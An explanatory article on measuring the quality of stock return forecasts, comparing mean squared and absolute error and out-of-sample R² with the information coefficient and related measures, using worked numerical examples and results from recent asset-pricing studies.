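# The information coefficient and information ratio as measures of return forecasts, compared with MSE and MAE

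## Return forecasts and the error measures MSE and MAE

A return forecast is a numerical prediction of the return an asset will earn over a stated future period. The return is the asset's gain or loss over that period, including dividends, as a percentage of its starting price. Fund managers and academic economists produce these forecasts for thousands of stocks at a time and need a way to tell a good set from a bad one.

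Statisticians usually measure how far return forecasts fall from the outcomes, using the mean squared error (MSE) or the mean absolute error (MAE). Investors more often use the information coefficient, which is the correlation between forecasts and realised returns, and the information ratio, a portfolio's average gain over its benchmark divided by the variability of that gain. The two approaches can rank the same models in opposite orders, partly because of how the error measures are calculated and partly because stock returns are unusually hard to forecast.

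### The forecast table

Return forecasting starts with a table that has one row for each asset on each date. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (Peng and Wang, 2026), a study of neural networks for US stocks, uses a typical one, with about 5,000 stocks a month from 1963 to 2023, or 3.57 million rows. Each row contains information available to investors at the end of a month (153 characteristics of the company and eight measures of the state of the economy and the market) and the stock's return over the following month. For a row dated September 2023, the model may use only figures that were public by 30 September to forecast the return from 30 September to 31 October. Peng and Wang subtract the risk-free rate, the interest rate on short-term government debt, from each return, so their target is the excess return.

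The length of the future period is the forecast's horizon, here one month. All the assets on one date make up a cross-section, whereas one asset followed over many dates is a time series. A forecaster can be good at one and hopeless at the other. Someone may know which stocks will do better than their neighbours in October and have no idea whether the market will rise or fall. Here is an invented cross-section of that kind:

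| Stock | Forecast for October | Realised return in October | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2% | −1% | −3 points |
| B | +1% | −2% | −3 points |
| C | 0% | −3% | −3 points |
| D | −1% | −4% | −3 points |

The forecaster put the four stocks in exactly the right order and was three points too high on every one of them.

A fair test must be out of sample, meaning that it uses returns that were not used to fit the model. A model with enough parameters can fit past returns almost perfectly, including their random variation, so a close fit is little evidence that it will forecast next month's returns well. Peng and Wang first train on data from January 1963 to December 1986, then forecast the returns of February 1987 to January 1988. They add a year of data, refit, forecast the next year, and repeat until they have 443 months of forecasts. This is called an expanding window. *A new decomposition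 approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) instead uses a rolling window of fixed length, refitting the model each month to the latest 400 observations. A rolling window works better when markets change, but it leaves less data for fitting the model, which matters a good deal when the data are this noisy.

### From forecasts to a portfolio

The usual way to test whether stock forecasts can make money is to build a long-short portfolio. Each month the investor ranks the stocks by forecast return, buys the top tenth and sells short the bottom tenth. Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, which makes a profit if the price has fallen. The portfolio's return is the return of the top tenth minus that of the bottom tenth, so a rise or fall in the whole market largely cancels out. In the invented table, an investor who bought A and shorted D would have lost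 1% on A and made 4% on D, for a gain of 3% in a month when all four stocks fell and every forecast was wrong by three percentage points.

A high average return may only reflect high risk. The standard correction is the Sharpe ratio: the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return,

$$SR = \frac{\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

For a long-short portfolio, analysts normally skip the subtraction because the short sales pay for the purchases. They annualize a monthly ratio by multiplying it by √12, since over a year the average return grows twelvefold and the standard deviation, if the months are independent, grows by a factor of √12. Peng and Wang used residual networks, which are neural networks in which each added layer adjusts the output of earlier layers instead of replacing it. The long-short portfolios from their deepest networks earned an average of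 3.48% a month with a standard deviation of 5.82%, which gives a monthly ratio of 0.60 and an annual ratio of 2.07 before trading costs.

### Squared error and absolute error

Write $r_i$ for a realised return, $\hat r_i$ for the forecast of it, and $N$ for the number of forecasts, whether they come from one date or from many. Then

$$MSE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\hat r_i)^2, \qquad RMSE = \sqrt{MSE}, \qquad MAE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|r_i-\hat r_i|.$$

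The MSE is in squared percentage points, which are hard to interpret. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the returns. In the table of four stocks, the MSE is 9, and the RMSE and MAE are both 3%, but only because all the errors are the same size. Otherwise the RMSE is larger than the MAE, because squaring gives big errors extra weight. For example, one error of 10 points adds as much to the MSE as a hundred errors of one point.

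The choice between MSE and MAE affects which forecast is best, as well as how heavily large errors count. Suppose a stock returns −1% in nine periods out of ten and +19% in the other. Its mean return is +1% and its median is −1%. A forecaster who knows this but can't tell which period will be the good one must give the same forecast every period.

| Constant forecast | MSE | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
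| +1% (the mean) | 36 | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 0% | 37 | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| −1% (the median) | 40 | 6.3% | 2.0% |

Suppose a stock returns −1% in nine of ten periods and +19% in the other. A forecast of +1% misses by 2 points nine times and by 18 points once, so its MSE is (36 + 324)/10 = 36 and its MAE is 3.6 points. A forecast of −1% is exact nine times and misses by 20 points once, so its MSE is 400/10 = 40 and its MAE is 2 points. An analyst who chooses between these forecasts by MSE will therefore predict a rise, while one who chooses by MAE will predict a fall.

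The general result takes a line or two. For any constant forecast $f$ of a random return $r$,

$$E(r-f)^2 = Var(r) + (E[r]-f)^2,$$

and the second term disappears when $f$ equals the mean. For absolute error, imagine nudging the forecast up by a tiny amount. The error grows for every outcome below the forecast and shrinks by the same amount for every outcome above it, so the nudge helps as long as more than half of the outcomes lie above. The gains stop at the median. The same holds when the forecaster has useful information, with the mean and median then taken over what could still happen given that information.

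The distinction between the mean and the median matters for single stocks because their returns are not symmetric. A share can lose at most 100% of its value but can gain far more, which tends to pull the mean above the median. With symmetric returns, the two would coincide. The ten-period example exaggerates the gap for clarity, but its returns are skewed in the same way.

When outcomes are skewed, an uninformed forecaster can have a lower absolute error than an informed one. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates a volatile daily asset value that is small on most days and occasionally very large. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows the process and each day's true variance, and forecasts the true mean. Another, the "pessimist", forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has a much lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a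 slightly higher mean absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). The statistician does worse on absolute error because he forecasts the mean. If he used the same knowledge to forecast the median, which is 0.455 times the day's variance, his mean absolute error would fall to 0.86. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters beforehand which error measure will apply, or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and scoring them with a measure that suits it.

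Most investment purposes call for a forecast of the mean. A portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of its holdings' expected returns, and medians do not combine this way. The holder of the ten-period stock ends up about 8.7% richer (0.99⁹ × 1.19 ≈ 1.087) despite losing money in nine periods out of ten, while someone who trusted the median forecast would have stayed out or sold the stock short. This is an argument for MSE over MAE in return forecasting. However, a few extreme returns can dominate MSE. In the example, the single good period accounts for 324 of the 360 points of squared error in the mean forecast, and in real stock data a handful of extreme months can decide which of two models has the lower MSE.

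### Out-of-sample R² and the choice of benchmark

An RMSE of 6% means little on its own, since it depends mostly on how volatile the asset is. Researchers therefore compare a model's squared error with that of a simple benchmark forecast $b_i$, on data that played no part in the fitting:

$$R^2_{OOS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\hat r_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i-b_i)^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, zero means the model did no better than the benchmark, and a negative value, which is common, means it did worse. Against a benchmark of zero return, the forecaster in the four-stock table gets 1 − 36/30, or −20%, despite ranking the stocks correctly.

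*A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* defines the same ratio for both squared and absolute errors. For the ten-period stock, again with zero as the benchmark, the forecast of +1% scores +2.7% on squared errors and −29% on absolute errors, while the forecast of −1% scores −8.1% and +29%. Which forecast has the higher R² therefore depends on the error measure.

Forecasts of the market's return are usually compared with the historical average return up to the date of the forecast. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026), for example, a positive R² means that the model beat the historical average, and a model whose forecasts shrink to that average has an R² of zero. For single stocks, the usual benchmark is a forecast of zero. This practice dates back to *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020) by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly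 and Dacheng Xiu, which set the pattern for later machine learning studies of stock returns. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) also uses zero, because the historical average return of a single stock is a noisy estimate.

Suppose a stock's monthly returns are independent, with true mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A forecast of zero has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$. The average return over the past $n$ months has variance $\sigma^2/n$ around the true mean, so its expected squared error as a forecast is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Zero is therefore the better forecast whenever $n$ is below $\sigma^2/\mu^2$. For a stock with a mean of 0.8% a month and a standard deviation of 12%, which are round but plausible figures, the break-even is 225 months, or nearly 19 years. For a market index with a mean of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 4.5%,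 it is about 56 months, or less than five years, and researchers have many decades of market data.

So the historical average is a weak benchmark for a single stock and a strong one for the market. A weak benchmark makes every model look better than it is. For the same stock, forecasting zero every month requires no knowledge of the stock, yet it has an expected R² of about 1.2% against a 60-month historical average. As the next figures show, that is more than the best models achieve against a forecast of zero.

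The published comparisons fit this pattern. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) describes zero as even harder to beat than the historical average for individual stocks. For the US market's excess return, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found zero to be the easier benchmark. They made artificial forecasts by mixing a small share of the actual future return into a rolling average of past returns, then raised the share step by step. All their forecasts at least matched zero when the share was 3%, and the historical average when it was 4%. Industry portfolios seem to behave like the market. For 17 of them, *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) reports R² values that are generally lower against the historical average than against zero. The choice of benchmark matters little at a one-day horizon because, as *Enhancing a Risk Model by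 Adding Transient Statistical Factors* (2026) points out, the mean of a daily return is typically much smaller than its random fluctuations.

### How little of a return is predictable

If many investors could foresee that a share would rise next month, they would buy it now, and most of the rise would happen at once. The part of returns that can still be forecast is therefore small relative to the noise. According to *LambdaRankIC* (Lin, Su and Yang, 2026), Gu, Kelly and Xiu's best models in 2020 reached a monthly out-of-sample R² on the order of 0.5% for individual stocks. Six years later, Peng and Wang report averages between 0.09% and 0.33%, depending on the type and depth of the network.

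Peng and Wang's R² figures are not directly comparable with the older one. Before computing R², they drop the most extreme 5% of each month's forecasts, subtract the month's average forecast from the rest, and multiply the results by one constant fitted to the test returns. Fitting the constant this way raises R² because it prevents a negative result. Subtracting the average probably lowers R², since it discards any forecast of the market as a whole. Either way, R² is a fraction of one percent.

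If a forecast of zero has an RMSE of 12% a month, a model with an R² of 0.5% has an RMSE of 11.97%. Judged by RMSE, a state-of-the-art model is almost indistinguishable from no model at all. Yet small differences in expected return can add up when an investor holds hundreds of stocks on each side of a long-short portfolio and much of the noise averages out. Lin and colleagues conclude, as many practitioners had before them, that when forecasts are so inaccurate in levels, their ranking is far more useful than the forecasts themselves.

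For the market as a whole the best monthly figures are somewhat higher, at 1–2%, according to Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*. They argue that even these understate how predictable the market really is. Suppose that a return is the sum of a predictable part $f$ and pure noise with variance $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$. The expected squared error of an estimate $\hat f$ is then

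$$MSE = E(f-\hat f)^2 + \sigma^2_\varepsilon.$$

A large MSE may therefore mean that there is nothing to predict, or that there is something and the model has too little data to learn it. Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the first term, relative to the noise, which they can compute from the predictors alone. Call it $L$. The R² of someone who knew $f$ exactly must be at least

$$\frac{R^2_{OOS}+L}{1+L}.$$

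For instance, a model with an R² of zero and an $L$ of 0.25 would imply a true predictability of at least 20%. Their results for the US market are similar, with a negative measured R² and an implied lower bound of 20%.

This claim is striking and seems to warrant some caution, because the main theorem assumes that noise has the same variance every month and is independent over time, whereas markets go through calm and turbulent periods. Even if the bound holds, it describes an ideal forecaster. An investor with a finite history still has to work with models whose measured R² is 2% at best.

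### Taking out each date's average

In a long-short portfolio only the differences between stocks matter, and the ordinary MSE mixes those differences up with errors about the general level of the market. Yufeng Han, Ai He, David Rapach and Guofu Zhou devised a version that separates them. Their cross-sectional MSE first subtracts each date's average from both the returns and the forecasts, and only then measures the errors. In the notation of Salcher and colleagues, for a date with $n$ stocks,

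$$MSE^{CS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left[(r_i-\bar r)-(\hat r_i-\bar{\hat r})\right]^2,$$

where the weights $w_i$ reflect each company's market value and the two averages use the same weighting. Setting every $w_i$ to 1 and using plain averages gives the unweighted version. If every forecast on a date is off by the same amount $x$, the ordinary MSE is $x^2$ and the cross-sectional MSE is zero. The four-stock table is such a case. The average forecast is +0.5% and the average return −2.5%, and once these are gone forecasts and returns match exactly, so an MSE of 9 becomes 0.

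Han, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-sectional expected returns*, use the idea to adapt the out-of-sample R² to the cross-section, with a naive benchmark that ignores all information about individual companies. This also resolves most of the dispute over benchmarks, because subtracting the date's average turns any forecast that is the same for every stock into zero, whether it was originally zero or the market's historical average. In tests on US stocks from 1970 to 2021, with more than 200 company characteristics as inputs, their forecasting method beat the naive benchmark by a statistically significant margin. It was also more accurate than a random forest and a deep neural network, and a long-short portfolio based on it had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.65, against 0.47 for the market.

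The measure suits long-short investors but is no use to market timers, because it discards the part of the forecast they act on. Salcher and colleagues add that it is also unsuitable when an optimiser uses the forecasts to set the size of each position, because the forecasts' values then matter and not just their order. For that case they propose weighting each ordinary squared error by the size of the position in the optimised portfolio.

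Subtracting the average also doesn't correct for forecasts that are too extreme. Suppose the forecaster of the four stocks had doubled every number, to +4%, +2%, 0% and −2%. The order is still perfect and the long-short portfolio is the same, but the unweighted cross-sectional MSE rises from 0 to 1.25, the same as if the forecaster had given all four stocks the same number. The information coefficient doesn't change, because doubling every forecast leaves a correlation the same.

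## How the information coefficient is computed

The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between forecasts and realised returns. It is 1 when the two lie exactly on an upward-sloping line, −1 when they lie exactly on a downward-sloping line, and roughly 0 when the forecasts are useless. The forecasts for the four stocks in the invented October table have an IC of 1, even though each was three points too high.

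According to *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models* (2020), the IC of a realistic model can hardly differ much from zero and is often very volatile. Because the values are so small, choices that seem minor, such as which stocks to include or how to average over dates, can halve the IC or reverse its sign.

### Where the measure came from

In 1973, Jack Treynor and Fischer Black used the correlation between forecasts and returns in one of the earliest models of active management, which means trying to beat the market by choosing securities. The CFA Institute, which sets professional exams for investment analysts, credits them in its 2026 curriculum with applying portfolio theory to choosing individual securities.

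The correlation came to be called the "information coefficient" only after Treynor and Black's work, according to Satchell and Williams (2010) in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Forecasting Skill in Financial Markets*, and it isn't clear who coined the name. Ambachtsheer and Farrell (1979), in *Can Active Management Add Value?*, made the correlation between judgments about stocks and their later returns one of five building blocks of active management. Coggin and Hunter (1983), in *Problems in Measuring the Quality of Investment Information*, wrote that many investment firms were using the "information coefficient" to assess analysts and valuation models, so the term was probably established by the end of the 1970s.

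### The calculation step by step

*Which Past Matters?* (Chalvatzis, 2026) used the IC to compare neural networks that forecast US stock returns over horizons of 5 minutes to two hours. The calculation starts with the universe, the set of stocks to include. At the beginning of each month, Chalvatzis selected up to 1,000 of the most heavily traded common stocks, excluding any with a price below $5 or average daily trading below $10 million. This selection uses only earlier data. Testing old forecasts on today's largest companies would instead use knowledge that no forecaster had at the time about which companies would do well.

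Next, each forecast is matched with the return over the period it predicts. Chalvatzis's models produced forecasts every 30 minutes, starting at 10:00 New York time. The 60-minute forecast made at 11:00, for example, is matched with the return from 11:00 to 12:00. Forecasts whose horizon runs past the market close are excluded.

For each forecast time $t$, the analyst then computes one correlation across all the stocks:

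$$IC_t = \frac{\sum_i (\hat r_{i,t}-\bar{\hat r}_t)(r_{i,t}-\bar r_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat r_{i,t}-\bar{\hat r}_t)^2\;\sum_i (r_{i,t}-\bar r_t)^2}}.$$

Here $\hat r_{i,t}$ is the forecast for stock $i$, $r_{i,t}$ is the return that followed, and the bars mark averages over the stocks at that time. The formula is the Pearson correlation between forecasts and returns. A stock adds to the numerator when its forecast and its return are both above average or both below. The denominator cancels the units, so the forecasts can be percentages or scores from 1 to 10.

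The last step is to average over time,

$$\overline{IC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} IC_t.$$

Chalvatzis averaged the correlations within each trading day and then averaged the daily results. The test covered 5,394 forecast times on 451 days between January 2025 and October 2026, with about 973 stocks at each time.

The IC depends on the starting price used to compute the return. Satchell and Williams point out that the price may move between the time an analyst sees it and the time anyone trades on the research. Suppose the analyst sees $100, the order goes through at $106, and the stock ends at $108. The return is 8% from the analyst's price and 1.9% from the investor's. An IC computed from the analyst's price measures the analyst's foresight, while one computed from the investor's price measures how much of that foresight was left for the investor. In theory, if a forecaster with real influence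 on the market foresaw prices perfectly, the resulting trades would move today's price to the future price, and the measured IC would drop to zero.

One way to test the alignment is to delay every forecast by one period and compute the IC again. A large drop means the forecasts go stale very quickly or future information has leaked into them. *AlphaSchema* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write trading signals for Chinese stocks, and its search deducts points from any signal whose IC falls when the signal is delayed.

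### Pearson and rank correlation

A single extreme return can dominate a Pearson correlation. Many analysts therefore also report a rank IC, which is the Spearman correlation: they replace each forecast and each return by its rank among the stocks on that date, then apply the same formula to the ranks. When no two stocks tie, this simplifies to

$$IC^{rank}_t = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

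where $n$ is the number of stocks and $d_i$ is the difference between a stock's two ranks. Here is an invented date on which the two measures disagree:

| Stock | Forecast score | Return | Rank of score | Rank of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +30% | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | −3% | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −2% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | −1% | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0% | 1 | 4 |

The Pearson IC is 0.65, and stock A contributes 50.4 of the 58 in its numerator. The rank differences are 0, 3, 1, −1 and −3. Their squares add up to 20, so the rank IC is 1 − 120/120 = 0. Without stock A, both measures would be −1, because the forecaster ranked the other four stocks in exactly reverse order.

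The Pearson IC of 0.65 reflects a profit that an investor could have made. Suppose the investor takes positions in proportion to each score's distance from the average: two units of A, one of B, none of C, and short positions of one unit of D and two of E. The profit is 60 − 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 58, which is the numerator of the Pearson IC. But comparing it with the rank IC shows that the gain came from a jump in one stock, which is weak evidence of skill.

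The gap between rank IC and Pearson IC varies by market. It was small for Chalvatzis's best 5-minute model, which had a rank IC of 0.0190 and a Pearson IC of 0.0177. Yi and colleagues tested eleven methods on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and the rank IC was higher for all of them. One neural network had a rank IC of 0.059 and a Pearson IC of 0.038. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaPROBE*, found the same pattern for nine methods on three Chinese indexes. This may be because the models order ordinary stocks fairly well but miss the ones whose prices jump.

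### Across stocks, over time, or pooled

The calculation so far has been cross-sectional, with one correlation for each date. This is the usual meaning of the IC in stock selection, and *Active Risk and Information Ratio* (Qian and Hua, 2004) uses this definition for equity portfolios. A time-series IC correlates one asset's forecasts with its returns over many dates. Satchell and Williams use the term in this sense, for an investor who repeatedly forecasts the price of the same asset. A pooled IC is a single correlation across all stocks and dates.

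These can give opposite answers from the same data. Take three stocks on two dates, with forecasts and returns in percent:

| Stock | Forecast, date one | Return, date one | Forecast, date two | Return, date two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 3 | −1.2 | −1 |
| Y | 1.1 | 2 | −1.1 | −2 |
| Z | 1.2 | 1 | −1.0 | −3 |

On both dates the forecaster ranks the stocks in reverse order, so the cross-sectional IC is −1, but the pooled correlation is 0.90.

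Pooling mixes differences between stocks with differences between dates. The forecaster correctly predicted that all three stocks would rise on date one and fall on date two. The gap between the two dates contributes 13.2 to the numerator of the pooled correlation, and the ordering of the stocks within each date contributes −0.4, for a total of 12.8. The time-series correlation is +1 for each stock, but this means nothing here because a correlation computed from two observations is always +1 or −1 when their values differ.

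The pooled correlation of 0.90 would mislead someone choosing among stocks, since buying Z and shorting X would have lost 2% on both dates. The high figure reflects market timing, because buying everything on date one and shorting everything on date two would have done well. Real forecasts rarely swing this neatly, but any model that uses the state of the economy will tend to raise and lower all its forecasts together. Pooling then mixes some market timing into what looks like a measure of stock selection. Subtracting each date's average from the forecasts and the returns before pooling removes this problem, and the pooled correlation in the example becomes −1 too.

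Pooling also changes how much each date counts, because dates with more stocks supply more observations.

### Choices that change the number

Subtracting the market's return from every stock's return does not change a cross-sectional IC, because shifting all the returns by the same amount does not affect a correlation. The market affects the IC only because some stocks react to it more strongly than others. A forecast that favours those stocks will have a positive IC when the market rises and a negative one when it falls, even if it contains no information about the individual companies.

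Sector differences can distort the IC more. Suppose an analyst scores three technology stocks 6, 5 and 4 and three utilities 3, 2 and 1. The technology stocks return 5%, 6% and 7%, and the utilities 1%, 2% and 3%. The IC is 0.63, and all of it comes from preferring technology to utilities. If the analyst subtracts each sector's average from both the scores and the returns, the IC is −1. Subtracting the sector averages from the returns alone gives −0.48. A published IC "adjusted for sector" could reasonably mean either calculation.

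Chalvatzis goes further and removes five risk factors, which are common influences on many stocks at once: the market, momentum (the tendency of past winners to keep winning), short-term reversal, volatility and liquidity. For each forecast time and horizon, a regression across stocks estimates how much each factor earned. The return that counts is the residual,

$$y_{i,t} = r_{i,t} - b_{i,t}^{\mathsf T}\hat f_t,$$

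where $b_{i,t}$ contains the stock's exposures to the factors, known beforehand, and $\hat f_t$ contains the estimated factor returns. Heavily traded stocks have more weight in this regression. A stock that trades $400 million a day normally counts twice as much as one that trades $100 million. Ding and Martin (2017), in *The fundamental law of active management*, also define the IC on residual returns.

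Whether to adjust returns depends on how the investor plans to use the forecast. A forecast that only picks up momentum may have a good IC on raw returns and a poor one on residual returns. That is a serious weakness for a fund that hedges its momentum exposure or already has a cheaper source of it, but it may not matter to a fund that wants the exposure.

A few volatile stocks can largely determine a Pearson IC, because a stock whose return is 8 percentage points from the average adds 64 times as much to the variance of returns as a stock that is 1 point away. Some analysts therefore divide each return by the stock's own recent volatility before computing the correlation. This makes the most sense for investors who hold smaller positions in riskier stocks, because each stock's influence on the IC is then closer to its influence on the portfolio.

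Analysts' ratings often take only a few values, so many stocks tie. The standard solution, which Chalvatzis uses, is to give tied stocks the average of the ranks they occupy. Suppose five stocks return 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, and an analyst rates the best two "buy" and the others "hold". With average ranks, the rank IC is 0.87. If the software instead breaks ties by their row order in the file, the rank IC can range from 0.5 to 1. When every stock has the same score, the correlation is undefined and that date has to be left out.

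**Weighting.** An unweighted IC counts the smallest company as much as the largest. A large investor can't treat them alike, and may prefer to weight each stock in the correlation by its market value or trading volume. The dates also need weights. Suppose a full trading day has 12 forecast times with an average IC of 0.01, and a shortened day has six with an average of 0.04. Weighting the two days equally gives an average of 0.025, while weighting all 18 forecast times equally gives 0.02. Chalvatzis weights days equally.

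**Missing stocks.** Chalvatzis could match only about 87% of forecasts with a return, because the price data lacked some of the exact minutes needed. Most of the gaps were presumably in less active stocks, so the published ICs may describe actively traded stocks better than the rest. At horizons of a month or more, the concern is companies that fail. If a stock stops trading after losing 90% of its value and the analyst drops it, a forecaster who ranked it last gets no credit and one who ranked it first is not penalized. It is better to keep such stocks and use the return an investor would actually have received. Very small cross-sections are also a problem, and Chalvatzis computes a correlation only when at least 20 stocks have valid returns.

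### The version for up-or-down calls

Some forecasters predict only whether a price will rise or fall. *The information coefficient* (2024), a blog post about judging traders, uses a simpler formula for this case:

$$IC = 2p - 1,$$

where $p$ is the share of correct predictions. Being right half the time gives 0, being right 55% of the time gives 0.10, and a perfect record gives 1.

If "up" is coded as +1 and "down" as −1, the product of a forecast and its outcome is +1 when the forecast is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the average product is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. This equals the correlation if rises and falls are equally common among both the forecasts and the outcomes. Otherwise the two can differ. In a market that rises in 60% of months, someone with no skill who always says "up" gets 0.20 from the formula, but the correlation is undefined because the forecast never changes.

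Even under ideal conditions, the hit-rate version is not comparable with an ordinary IC. If forecasts and returns follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero and correlation $\rho$, the share of correct signs is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

A Pearson IC of 0.05 corresponds to predicting the direction of returns correctly 51.6% of the time, which is a hit-rate IC of 0.03.

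The hit rate also ignores the size of gains and losses. A trader who makes 1% on each of six trades and loses 3% on each of four has a hit-rate IC of 0.20 but has lost money. Satchell and Williams used the hit rate in earlier work to keep the mathematics simple, and switched to the correlation once they let investors forecast prices over a continuous range. The correlation seems preferable when the data allow either measure.

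### Keeping the sign

A negative IC can be valuable because an investor can reverse a signal that reliably ranks stocks backwards. Guo and colleagues therefore define the IC as the absolute value of the average daily correlation.

Reporting the absolute value of the IC can mislead, because an investor must know which way to use the signal before the returns arrive. Suppose a signal has an average IC of +0.04 in the years used to select it and −0.04 in the test years. The absolute value is 0.04 in both periods, so the signal looks stable and useful, but anyone who bought the stocks it ranked highest in the test years would have tended to lose money. The absolute value also makes signals with no skill look better than they are. If two useless signals happen to have ICs of +0.01 and −0.01, their average IC is zero, but their average absolute IC is 0.01. A safer procedure is to fix the direction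 on the training data, reversing the signal if necessary, and then report the test IC with its sign.

Guo and colleagues' main comparison is probably unaffected. They also report the ICIR, the average IC divided by its standard deviation over time. Their formula keeps the sign, and the ICIR is positive for every method they test.

### Typical values

The ranges below run from the worst to the best method in each test. The US figures are for Chalvatzis's twelve individual models. The 5-day Chinese figures come from Yi and colleagues and the 20-day ones from Guo and colleagues.

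| Market | Horizon | Test period | Pearson IC | Rank IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, heavily traded stocks | 5 minutes | Jan 2025–Oct 2026 | 0.009–0.018 | 0.010–0.019 |
| US, heavily traded stocks | 120 minutes | Jan 2025–Oct 2026 | 0.003–0.007 | 0.001–0.008 |
| China, large companies (CSI 300) | 5 days | 2023–2025 | 0.021–0.038 | 0.029–0.059 |
| China, large companies (CSI 300) | 20 days | Jul 2022–Jun 2025 | 0.014–0.058 | 0.020–0.072 |
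| China, mid-sized companies (CSI 500) | 20 days | Jul 2022–Jun 2025 | 0.028–0.063 | 0.058–0.088 |
| China, small companies (CSI 1000) | 20 days | Jul 2022–Jun 2025 | 0.049–0.090 | 0.070–0.114 |

Some papers report the IC as a percentage. An IC of "1.90%" is then a correlation of 0.0190, not a return of 1.90%.

The higher Chinese figures don't show that the Chinese models are better, because the market and the horizon differ, and Chalvatzis's models had to forecast the returns that remained after removing five risk factors. The IC also depends on which stocks are included, even within one study. When Guo and colleagues re-ran five methods published in 2025, the Pearson ICs were between 0.040 and 0.050 for large companies and between 0.073 and 0.086 for small ones, so company size made far more difference than the choice of method. Small companies may be easier to forecast because fewer investors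 study them, but their shares also cost more to trade.

A method's IC also doesn't carry over from one study to the next. Both Chinese studies tested R&D-Agent, an AI system that writes its own trading signals, on the CSI 300. Its Pearson IC was 0.049 in Guo and colleagues' 20-day test and 0.024 in Yi and colleagues' 5-day test.

Small as they are, these correlations can be worth money. For normally distributed forecasts and returns, a stock's expected return above the average is roughly

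$$IC \times \sigma \times z,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of returns across stocks and $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the stock's forecast exceeds the average forecast. With an IC of 0.03 and a $\sigma$ of 10%, a stock one standard deviation above average should beat the average by 0.3%. The top tenth of stocks should beat the bottom tenth by about 1.05% over the forecast horizon, before trading costs.

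In 1983 Coggin and Hunter judged that an IC covering every stock on the New York Stock Exchange was unlikely to exceed 0.10. In the table, only the rank ICs for small Chinese companies are higher than that. Even an IC with a respectable average can vary widely between periods. When Chalvatzis averaged the forecasts of all twelve models, the combined 5-minute forecast had a rank IC of 0.037 in the first half of 2025, 0.003 in the second half, and 0.010 in 2026 up to 20 October.

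## Why correlation and error measures rank models differently

Forecasts at the wrong level or on the wrong scale have larger errors than they need to, but their correlation with returns is unaffected. Suppose five stocks return 4%, 2%, 0%, −2% and −4% over a month, and three forecasters predicted the following returns, in the same order:

| Forecasts (%) | MSE | MAE | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2.4 | undefined |
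| 12, 6, 0, −6, −12 | 32 | 4.8 | 1 |
| −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 8.82 | 2.52 | −1 |

The second forecaster ranked every stock correctly, and the third ranked them in exactly reverse order. An investor who bought the stock with the highest forecast and shorted the one with the lowest would have made 8% by following the second forecaster and lost 8% by following the third. Yet the third forecaster scores better than the second on both error measures, and the one who predicted zero for everything scores better than either. The third forecaster's forecasts were always in the wrong direction, but they were so close to zero that they added little to the errors.

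### Splitting the squared error into three parts

Write $\bar f$ and $\bar y$ for the average forecast and average return, $s_f$ and $s_y$ for their standard deviations, and $\rho$ for the correlation between them. The average of any squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to the forecast errors, this gives

$$MSE = (\bar f-\bar y)^2 + s_f^2 + s_y^2 - 2\rho s_f s_y.$$

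Adding and subtracting $\rho^2 s_y^2$ turns the last three terms into a square and a remainder:

$$MSE = (\bar f-\bar y)^2 + (s_f-\rho s_y)^2 + (1-\rho^2)s_y^2.$$

The first term is the error in level. The second is the error in scale, which is zero when the standard deviation of the forecasts is $\rho s_y$. The third is the error that would remain if the forecasts were shifted and rescaled in the best way. The IC is $\rho$, so it does not depend on the level or spread of the forecasts.

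All the error of the second and third forecasters in the example is in the scale term. The second forecaster's forecasts have a standard deviation of 8.49, three times the ideal 2.83, and the square of the difference is 32. For the third forecaster, $\rho$ is −1, so the ideal value is −2.83, which no standard deviation can equal because standard deviations can't be negative. The scale term therefore includes the error from forecasts that move opposite to returns. In the earlier table of four stocks, where every forecast was three points too high, the whole MSE of 9 is in the level term.

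Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, published a closely related decomposition in 1988. His was for a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference forecast. If the reference is the average outcome, the skill score is an R², and dividing the identity by $s_y^2$ and subtracting it from one gives

$$R^2 = \rho^2 - \left(\rho-\frac{s_f}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar f-\bar y}{s_y}\right)^2.$$

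Climate scientists still use the score in this form, for example in *Comparison of indicators to evaluate the performance of climate models* (2023).

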